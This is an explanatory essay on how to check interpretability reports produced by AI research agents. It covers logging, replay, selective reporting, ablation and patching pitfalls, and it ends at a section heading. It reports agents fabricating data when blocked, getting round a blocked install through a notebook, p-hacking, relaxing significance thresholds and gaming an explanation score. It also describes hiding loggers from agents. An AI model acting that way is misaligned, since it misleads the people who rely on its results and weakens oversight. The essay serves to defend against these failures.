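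Bai and colleagues don't report how their experts divided their hours among these parts, but their results suggest that setting up can take a large share. The items on code quality failed 60% of the time on average, often because of missing packages, models that wouldn't load or arrays of the wrong shape. One human project included a notebook file too malformed to open. A checker has to decide whether to repair such a file or fail the claim that depends on it, and either choice takes time.

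Whether the check is worth its cost depends on the alternative. Let A be the cost of the agent's work and D the cost of having an expert do the same work from scratch. If every report passed, using the agent would save money whenever A + C was less than D. But some reports fail beyond repair, and then an expert has to do the work anyway. If that happens to a share q of reports, the agent saves money only when

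A + C < (1 − q) × D

Suppose an expert hour costs $100, checking a report takes 2.3 hours, and the agent's work and the reruns together cost $70, so the left side is $300. If the expert would need 40 hours to do the work, D is $4,000, and the agent saves money as long as fewer than 92.5% of its reports fail. If the expert would need four hours, D is $400, and the agent saves money only if fewer than 25% fail. For the same checking cost, the more expert time a question would take, the higher the failure rate at which the agent still saves money.

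Bai and colleagues found that a thorough check takes a few hours, but they didn't measure D, so their study doesn't show whether checking takes less time than redoing the work. Their failure rates also don't give a value for q. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but a missing package is easy to fix, and a project with one can still reach the right conclusion.

The condition also leaves out the harm done by wrong reports that pass. Adding the expected cost of these errors, M, gives

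A + C + M < (1 − q) × D

Replacing the expert with an evaluating agent reduces C but may increase M, since MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the 87 failures that the experts found. A compromise is to have a person review only what the agent flags. MechEvalAgent flagged 118 failures in 30 projects, or about four per project. Assuming each takes ten minutes to confirm or dismiss, a person would spend about 40 minutes on each project instead of 2.2 hours. They would still miss any failure the agent hadn't flagged.

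### Judging can take days

Judging can take more time than the other parts of checking, even for people who know the question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to powerful processors for its experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

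The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues don't report exact hours, but they write that this kind of grading requires "days on the review", which is why they studied only two papers. The agents used roughly $1,000 and $1,200 of their API credit. Two eight-hour days of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $1,600, more than either agent used. The API figures exclude the processor time for the experiments.

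Rerunning the code would have revealed little of what was wrong, because the reviewers objected to what the agents took the results to mean. The agents could do the engineering, and they supplied a script to reproduce all the results. In the personality paper, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which the reviewer called potentially circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer also recognized the paper's proposed alternative as a method other researchers had already published, which a checker would need to know the field to spot.

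The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, one of which cost $60 a review and two of which were free. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so that doesn't show whether it could recognize a good one. Reading a list of complaints from such a tool is quick, but working out which ones matter still takes an expert.

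The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made their grades harsher. They had also spent months on those questions, so a reader without that background might need more time or miss flaws that the reviewers found.

Both reports failed, so q was 1 in the cost model and the agents saved nothing on the main questions, however quick the checks were. Two papers are far too few to estimate a general failure rate. The agents also produced a few minor findings that the reviewers considered relevant, but the model doesn't include their value.

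### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

These studies measured how long people spent checking when they were asked to check carefully. In ordinary work, the amount of checking also depends on how much output arrives. Software companies faced this problem earlier and on a larger scale than interpretability researchers. Their programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code.

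*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference largely with automated review:

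| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests that received written comments from a person rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Careful reviewing per person hardly changed, as the median reviewer still completed about three reviews with comments a month. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

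Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The study reports this as a correlation, because AI-written changes may differ from others in ways it couldn't measure.

The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests it accepted and the share it later reversed both stayed roughly flat. This could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that automated review replaced it well. But these measures can miss defects that take a long time to appear, and the study covers a single company that was unusually committed to AI.

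A similar result would be less reassuring in interpretability research. Faulty software often breaks something people use, and then someone reverses the change. A wrong description of an attention head may cause no visible problem until another researcher builds on it, so a low number of retractions would be weak evidence that few claims are wrong.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A research team could similarly fix its expert hours for checking before deciding how many reports to request. With 23 hours a week and 2.3 hours per report, it can thoroughly check ten reports a week.

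## What does replaying the agent's logged experiments establish?

Replaying an agent's experiments means running its logged code again on the same inputs to check whether the results match the reported numbers. This is the simplest check to automate, which helps a team with few expert hours. A match shows that the code produces those numbers, but the code may still measure something other than what the report describes, and the agent may have left out experiments that went badly.

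### What the log must hold

Suppose an agent patched head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. To repeat that experiment exactly, a checker needs everything in this table.

| Item | Example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-2 small, with an identifier for the exact weights | The checker tests a different model with a similar name |
| Prompts | All 500 sentences in full | Other names or wordings give other results |
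| Location of the change | Output of head 9.9 at the last word | Patching at every word has a different effect |
| Source of the patched value | The same sentences with unrelated names | Another source removes different information |
| Metric | Score of the right name minus score of the wrong one | The checker compares two different quantities |
| Seed | The number that fixes the program's random choices | The program draws different names or samples |
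| Software versions | The version of each code library | A default setting may have changed |
| Raw output | Both scores for every prompt, before and after patching | The checker can compare only averages |

Two runs can have the same average but different scores on most prompts, and readers can't tell whether a few odd sentences produced the whole effect without seeing the individual scores. This raw output is easy to neglect because only the average has to go in the report.

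GPT-2 small is a fixed file that anyone can download, but a model that a company runs on its own servers can change while keeping its name. This matters if the agent used such a model to write prompts or score answers. TRACE, an auditing tool for agents described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), therefore records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports.

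Many developers of research agents don't publish records this detailed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Someone who commissions a report can ask for these records, provided the software saved them.

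### Why the agent should not write the log

An agent that writes its own log can omit, tidy up or invent steps. Ding and colleagues describe models that make up a tool's output instead of calling the tool. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of several months of using agents for interpretability, reports that agents sometimes generated synthetic data when a bug or a blocked download stopped them from getting real data. They justified this by saying that the figure showed the trend they would expect. If such an agent also kept the log, the invented result could appear there too.

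The software that runs the agent's code can log it automatically, so the agent doesn't choose what gets recorded. Goodfire's *Scribe* is a server that sits between the agent and the program that runs its Python code. It saves the code and all its output, including errors and images, to a notebook (a file that combines code, results and notes) with the date and time in its name. TRACE goes further by hiding its logger from the agent and recording every change to the files in the agent's workspace.

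Goodfire also found notebooks tidier than script files. Agents that worked with scripts tended to leave near-duplicates with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", so a reader would have to work out which one produced the reported number.

*Seer*, another tool for interpretability agents, also saves notebooks continually. Its users define the software environment, the agent's tools and its prompts in code, so someone else can rebuild them. According to its documentation, a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a processor that rents for about $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to between $0.17 and $2. Replaying the finished code should usually cost no more, because it skips the time the agent spent deciding what to do.

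A result in a notebook may depend on code that someone has since changed or deleted, because notebooks keep variables in memory and let users run blocks of code in any order. marimo, which makes a competing notebook, claims that over 75% of the Jupyter notebooks on GitHub don't run from top to bottom and that 96% don't reproduce. Those figures don't describe notebooks that Scribe recorded. But Goodfire counts an agent's ability to fix and rerun a single block as an advantage, and that is how such problems arise. The remedy is to run the whole notebook from the top in a fresh session.

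Automatic logging also covers only what passes through the logging software. Goodfire has seen agents try to install a package from the command line, get blocked, and install it through the notebook instead. The notebook would record that installation, but it would not record an experiment the agent ran from the command line. To be confident that a log is complete, the team has to ensure that the agent can reach the model only through the logged route.

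### A replay, step by step

Suppose a report claims that patching a certain head lowers the model's average lead for the right name from 3.56 to 3.38, an effect of 0.18. The checker installs the recorded software versions, loads the same weights and prompts, and runs the notebook from top to bottom. They then compare the new output with the logged output, and the logged output with the report. The second comparison takes a minute and is easy to forget. A checker who skips it could reproduce the logged 3.38 and not notice that the report gave the figure as 2.38.

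A replay may not match the logged numbers to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a result that depends on a near tie, such as which word the model ranks first.

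The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and should choose it before seeing the new numbers. The 5% that Bai and colleagues set for MechEvalAgent suits a tool that redoes the experiments and may make slightly different choices, but it is too loose for rerunning identical code. In the example, a replayed score of 3.54 is within 5% of 3.38, but the effect has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.02. Applying the tolerance to the effect instead of the scores would catch this drop.

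If the numbers differ by more than the tolerance, the checker can compare the two logs step by step to find where they first diverge. For example, a different set of prompts at step two would explain all the later differences.

### The acronym that replay would have missed

One of the agents in the study by Bai and colleagues investigated how a model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The agent evaluated the circuit it had found using a correlation based on the model's scores, and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent repeated the work and got 0.72 in all three runs. The difference is 8% or 9%, depending on which value is the base, and both exceed the tolerance.

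The cause was one line of code that calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the agent hadn't disclosed in its report. MechEvalAgent followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset.

Rerunning the agent's own code would have returned 0.66 again without revealing the error, because the code itself stopped after 20 examples. MechEvalAgent caught the error because it carried out the method as described. A reader could also have caught it by comparing the line that set the 20-example limit with the description.

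The higher value doesn't show that the agent's circuit was wrong, since the repeated experiment found an overlapping circuit with a better correlation than the reported one. Twenty examples are also very few. If the measure was an ordinary correlation across 20 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The report was wrong to present a rough estimate from a small sample as if it described the whole dataset.

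### Which errors replay catches

| Error | Does replay catch it? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented a number | Yes | No logged run returns it |
| The agent miscopied a number | Yes | Comparing the log with the report |
| Code is broken or files are missing | Yes | The replay stops |
| The agent used only part of the data | No | Comparing the code with the stated method |
| The code calculates the wrong thing | No | Reading the code, or testing it on a case with a known answer |
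| The agent chose prompts that favor its claim | No | New prompts, or a list fixed in advance |
| The agent left out failed attempts | No | A complete log |

Invented numbers are a particular risk when an agent repeats published work, because it may have seen the results in training. An agent that studied the name circuit in GPT-2 small could write that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's lead without measuring it. As Ding and colleagues point out, the code might look entirely plausible, and someone who graded only the write-up would find the number correct. A logged run that returned the number would show that the agent had measured it.

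Missing files are just as easy to detect, and human researchers also leave files out. Bai and colleagues found that one published project on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its reported analyses, so nobody could replay them.

The errors that replay misses are ones the agent built into the code or made before running it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code can run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. For example, a program that averages over the wrong heads will do so again on every replay. Even when the code is correct, replay doesn't establish whether it was a good test of the claim.

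A replay can also fail to expose made-up data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two automated research systems a classification task in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong. A system that learned the task perfectly should have scored about 80% or 70%. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. If the logged code generates easy data, rerunning it produces the same data and the same perfect score, though anyone who read the log would see where the data came from.

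### Attempts the report leaves out

Selective reporting is harder to spot because every number in the report can be genuine. Imagine a head that contributes nothing to a task. An agent tests it with 20 combinations of prompts and metrics, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning that it seems to show an effect by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

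1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If an agent makes 20 attempts to find an effect and reports only the one that worked, replaying that experiment will confirm the result. With the full log, the reader can see all 20 attempts and ask for stronger evidence. One standard way to set the bar is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the attention head being tested has no effect. A p-value of 1% would pass the threshold for a single test but not the corrected one. In practice the attempts would share many prompts and so wouldn't be independent, but the correction would still be valid, though stricter than necessary.

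Luo and colleagues showed that automated systems do select in this way. They gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the test scores. Researchers are supposed to keep test data aside for a final check, so the reversal shouldn't have affected the choice. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate that was worst on the training data. After the reversal, that candidate had the best test score, and the system picked it in 49% of 200 trials.

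Logs made this selection easier to detect. Luo and colleagues gave a language model a set of projects, half of which contained it, and asked the model to judge which ones did. The model was right 53.5% of the time when it saw only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. With them, it still missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects. The model was from 2025, so a current one may do better.

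Counting the logged attempts may also not be enough, because an agent can be guided by the data without running a formal test. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test would give a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents got one 54% to 98% of the time. Reporting the best of about 15 independent tests would produce the 54% rate. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

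Gunsilius and colleagues' solution is to rerun the agent as well as its code. They reset it, give it many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They also run the original analysis on each subsample to see where it looks favorable. The selection multiplier, λ, compares the two:

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks favorable) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

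By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when it looks good, λ is 2, so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. One agent analyzing real data on immigration and support for welfare explicitly tried to restrain its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

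The method needs many runs of the agent, and it doesn't account for a researcher revising the prompt after seeing results. It also needs a p-value to correct, and the agent-written projects in Bai and colleagues' study didn't include one.

Agents don't always skew their analysis, even when told to favor a hypothesis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents were told to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that clearly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the margins of error overlapped. The first agent changed its written verdicts instead. In one run it relaxed its threshold and counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. Replay would reproduce that p-value exactly, but only a threshold set beforehand would show that the agent had relaxed its standard.

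### Fixing the plan first

A plan for the patching experiment would specify the heads, the prompts, the metric and the size of effect that counts as success. By comparing the plan with a complete log, a reader can see which of the 20 attempts the agent planned and which it added later. The added attempts may be worthwhile exploration, but their results need a fresh test before anyone treats them as confirmed.

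The agent must not be able to rewrite its plan. MechEvalAgent checks whether the code carries out every step in the final version of the plan, and 23.3% of projects failed this check. An agent that changed its plan to match its results would pass. The software that runs the agent can prevent this by saving a dated copy of the plan before it gives the agent access to the model.

Even a dated plan proves little if someone has already run the experiment. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, works in medicine because the data don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that once a language model is released, a researcher can try several versions of an analysis on it and register the one that worked. It proposes committing to an analysis before the next model comes out. That doesn't help with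 a claim about GPT-2 small, which anyone has been able to run since 2019. But the person who commissions the report can get similar protection by withholding some prompts from the agent and running its finished code on them once.

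## Does the reported experiment test the claim it supports?

A replay can confirm every number in a report, but a correct number may still not support the claim based on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, calls one version of this problem an "estimand/claim mismatch", in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. In its example, a simple classifier used the internal states of BERT, a language model, to partly predict whether film reviews were positive, even though BERT's weights were random. A model with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, so reading a concept from a model's states doesn't show that the model uses it. Someone who ran the same analysis on a trained model might still report that the model computes sentiment.

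### A head that averages

Khan and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in the work of HyVE, their agent for explaining circuits. One of their small networks reads a string of letters and outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position. For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

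The agent proposed that this head collects the marks and computes the running fraction. To test this, it planned to replace the head's output with its average value and measure how the damage varied with the fraction. That experiment can show that the network needs the head, but not how the head computes the fraction. The head attends evenly to every position so far, but the agent stated in one of its explanations that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens.

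The ablation can't distinguish between the two accounts because, under both, the head's output rises with the true fraction, and so would the effect of removing it. At the third position of "c, x, a", even attention gives each letter a weight of 1/3, so the average of the marks is 1/3. If the head gave "x" twice the weight of other letters, the average would be 1/2. For "x, x, a", the averages would be 2/3 and 4/5. The network's correct answers can't distinguish between the accounts either, because later computation could convert one set of values into the other.

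A checker could read the attention weights directly, which takes one run of the network. They could then make the weights equal and see whether the output changes, as it should if the head favors "x".

The agent's test of the MLP was much better. The agent swapped the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, in both directions. If the MLP marks each "x", the network should then behave as if the letter itself had changed. The swaps produced 97% and 99% of the full effect of changing the letter.

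### How often agents run the right test

Khan and colleagues had two graduate students rate the agent's plans for 17 components, with four models running the agent. A plan scored 2 if it directly tested the hypothesis, 1 if it was relevant but incomplete, and 0 if it didn't test it. The averages below use the lower of the two ratings for each plan. One of the researchers separately rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations.

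| Model running the agent | Hypothesis follows from observations (0–2) | Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ by five points out of a possible 34 on only 17 components, so their order is uncertain. The first two columns show that the three strongest models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had seen, but often planned tests that didn't cover the whole hypothesis.

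A good plan also has to run, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's attempts to execute code failed. Many of its hypotheses remained unresolved. If no hypothesis is supported after three rounds, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. Readers therefore need to know whether an explanation passed its test or was kept only because it was the latest.

Agents without a fixed procedure may skip the test. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without telling it how to proceed. It made a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it described the circuits' tasks correctly 76.7% of the time, as often as HyVE did on the same circuits. Getting the task right is therefore poor evidence that an agent has tested its account of the mechanism.

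### The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

A causal intervention can also mislead. The circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B comes from *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which found that in such tasks, a few middle layers bring information about the numbers to the last position, where the model does the calculation. Khan and colleagues tested their ten components only on sums that the model got right, so its accuracy started at 100%.

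Three heads carry most of the information about the numbers, one for each number. Removing the head for the first number cuts accuracy to 19.2%, and removing the head for the second cuts it to 37.4%. Removing L15H3 (head 3 in layer 15), which carries the third number, cuts accuracy only to 74.7%, because two other heads can carry that number instead.

Removing only L16H1, one of these backups, doesn't lower accuracy, so the head seems to have no role. But if L15H3 and the other backup, L15H31, are already gone, removing L16H1 lowers accuracy from 41.4% to 12.1%. HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, first proposed that L16H1 was a main carrier of the third number, and rejected that hypothesis when removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by removing all three heads together.

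Testing every group of up to three of the ten components would take 175 ablations. This is practical, but it would miss any backup outside the ten.

Some late components seem to hold the answer when examined with the logit lens, but the model can do without them. The logit lens converts a component's output directly into scores for the next word, as if no later layers existed.

| Component | How often the logit lens ranks the right answer in the top five | Accuracy after removing the component |
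|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 20 | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| MLP in layer 29 | 39.4% | 100% |
| MLP in layer 31 | 56.6% | 99.0% |

Someone using only the logit lens would pick the layer 31 MLP as the most important and dismiss the one in layer 20. The layer 31 MLP also gives high scores to the three original numbers and to the sums of pairs, so its signal isn't specific to the answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE often wrongly treated such signals as causes, which led to wrong descriptions.

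The ablations in the table remove only one MLP at a time, which is the kind of test that made L16H1 look idle. They show that the model can do without either the layer 29 or the layer 31 MLP alone, but they can't rule out that each compensates when the other is removed.

### The choice of ablation

The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the removed component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which had an original faithfulness score of 87%. They varied what they removed, what they replaced it with, and at which words they made the replacement. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, which would mean that the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

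The score even depends on whether the checker averages the leads before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model leads by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit leads by 3 and 2. Their average leads are equal, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real circuit when they calculated the percentages first. Scores varied widely between prompts, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

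They also studied a small network that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, and asked whether one connection belonged to its circuit. The network uses this connection only to learn each token's position. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Setting it to zero removes the position information, and the network fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether finding the positions counts as part of the task. A reader who is told only "we ablated the connection" can't tell whether the researcher counted it.

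### Patches that open an unused route

Activation patching can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The risk arises when researchers patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrated this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

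hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it.

An input of 1 gives hidden units of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching only the third unit from the second input into the first produces (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally produces (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This patch switches on the second unit because the first unit differs between the two inputs. A researcher who saw only the output could conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

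Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used optimization to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which name came first in the sentence. Patching it reduced the model's lead for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased the lead. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. If the remaining part normally carried the signal, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. When they did the same to a direction in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

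In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between misleading and genuine directions in the three-unit network is artificial, because describing the same units in rotated coordinates can make the misleading direction the genuine one.

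Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that common interventions often put a model into internal states that ordinary inputs don't produce. They argue that whether this matters depends on the claim. For instance, if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the state, a claim about the model's output can still be true while a claim about an intermediate step is false.

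Measuring how unnatural a patched state looks doesn't reliably show whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models so they could tell which successful interventions depended on those pathways. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural states did worse than guessing at identifying those interventions.

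Liu and Chen had more success with a test that holds later neurons within their usual ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one subject–verb agreement experiment that deliberately excluded the direction known to carry the signal. The problem may be rare in ordinary use, but Liu and Chen's test can't detect every form of it.

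A simpler check is to compare a learned direction with the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a direction in a small Qwen model that changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as patching the whole state did. The effects of the parts very nearly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have had the opposite effect. Most of the excess in their experiments came from training methods that reward a larger effect.

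This comparison shows that a direction's effect is exaggerated, but not necessarily that the direction is wrong. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%.

### When the score rewards the wrong explanation

Reviewers may want to rely on an automatic score for the final explanation instead of judging each experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested how well such scores match careful human reading. They used 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each feature is a pattern that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has separated out from the model's activity. An automated tool, Delphi, had described when each feature is active.

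They read the 50 descriptions and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven didn't capture the right range of inputs, and seven described the text that activates a feature when its real role was to influence the next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. If those last three are not counted as failures, the failure rate is 32%.

Interpretability experts then wrote their own explanations for 27 features after testing prompts and artificially strengthening the features. A language model scored each explanation by using it to predict which sentences would activate the feature. The experts' explanations scored 58.0% on average, compared with 80.9% for an agent's and 85.1% for Delphi's.

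One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's description covered all three and scored 59%, while Delphi's covered only "so far" and scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful explanations lose points because their qualifications confuse the scoring model. The expert described another feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. This scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input, because the score doesn't measure effects on the output.

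The low scores don't prove that the experts were right. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' explanations better by standards they had set themselves, and the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small and may have struggled with complex descriptions. But the score did influence their agent's behaviour. In one run, the agent tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points and investigated no further. It also rarely tested a feature's effect on the model's output, because doing so didn't raise the score.

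Other agents have a similar incentive. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026) ranks explanations by seven automatic measures. By default, the ranking leaves out its optional causal test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised explanation beat the original for 79% of features. But the agent could make up to four revisions. If all five versions were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. So the 79% alone doesn't show that revising improved the explanations.

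### Questions for each experiment

A reviewer can start with the exact sentence that the experiment is supposed to support, and then ask:

- What other explanation would produce the same result, and which test would tell the two apart?
- Did the test run and support the claim, or did the agent keep an explanation it never confirmed?
- If removing a component had no effect, did the agent also remove its possible backups?
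- What did the ablation put in the component's place, and does the conclusion hold with another reasonable choice?
- If the agent patched a learned direction, how does the effect compare with patching the whole component?
- Would the same analysis also find something in a network with random weights?

An agent can run most of the extra experiments these questions call for, but judging whether they are the right experiments is harder to delegate. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between their two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.83 for whether the agent's final description of a component was correct, but only 0.37 for whether the planned experiment tested the hypothesis, and 0.46 for that second question in a larger set of plans.

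The raters had a reference answer for the descriptions, but for the plans they had to work out for themselves what each experiment left open. Language models' ratings of the plans agreed with the human ratings about as poorly, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.48. Khan and colleagues left the plan rating out of their benchmark's official scores.

The judgement is also hard to make quickly. One look at the running-fraction head's attention weights would have exposed the error, but only to someone who had thought to check whether the head attends evenly. A reader in a hurry would have seen a real ablation with a clear effect and a plausible conclusion, and would have had no obvious reason to look further.

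## How many claims in a long report must be checked?

A reader can question every experiment in a short report, but a long report may contain more than a hundred claims. Spot-checking means testing a sample of those claims to judge the whole report. The right sample size depends on whether the reader is worried about many false claims or a single one that would overturn the conclusion.

### Making the list

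A random sample has to come from a numbered list. Suppose an agent writes: "Head 9.9 copies the name, and ablating all the name movers lowers the lead by only 5% because backup heads take over." That sentence contains three claims:

| No. | Claim | Evidence to check | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | Copying test | None |
| 42 | Ablating all the name movers lowers the lead by 5% | Ablation log | Claim 12, which says which heads are name movers |
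| 43 | The drop is small because backup heads take over | Ablation of both groups together | Claim 42 |

Readers also need to note how they interpreted ambiguous claims. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced results, recommends storing the chosen interpretations with the results. In its small trial, an ambiguous claim was false under one interpretation and true under the other.

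A language model can draft the list of claims, but someone has to check it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an unfinished draft with some results still blank, describes a manual audit of 500 claims that software extracted from financial memos. All 500 kept their intended meaning, 96% began and ended in the right place, and 91% had the right type. But auditing the claims on a list doesn't show which claims are missing, and missing claims can't be selected for checking.

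Simple extraction rules can leave out the most important claims. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a tool that collects numbers from AI-written papers but skips whole numbers, because most are counts or years. It would miss "26 heads suffice", along with any claim made only in words. It also collects numbers that aren't results. People examined 256 of the numbers and found that 45 were settings or extraction errors. To estimate how much a list omits, a reader can pick a few pages at random, list the claims on them by hand and compare the two lists.

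### The sampling formula

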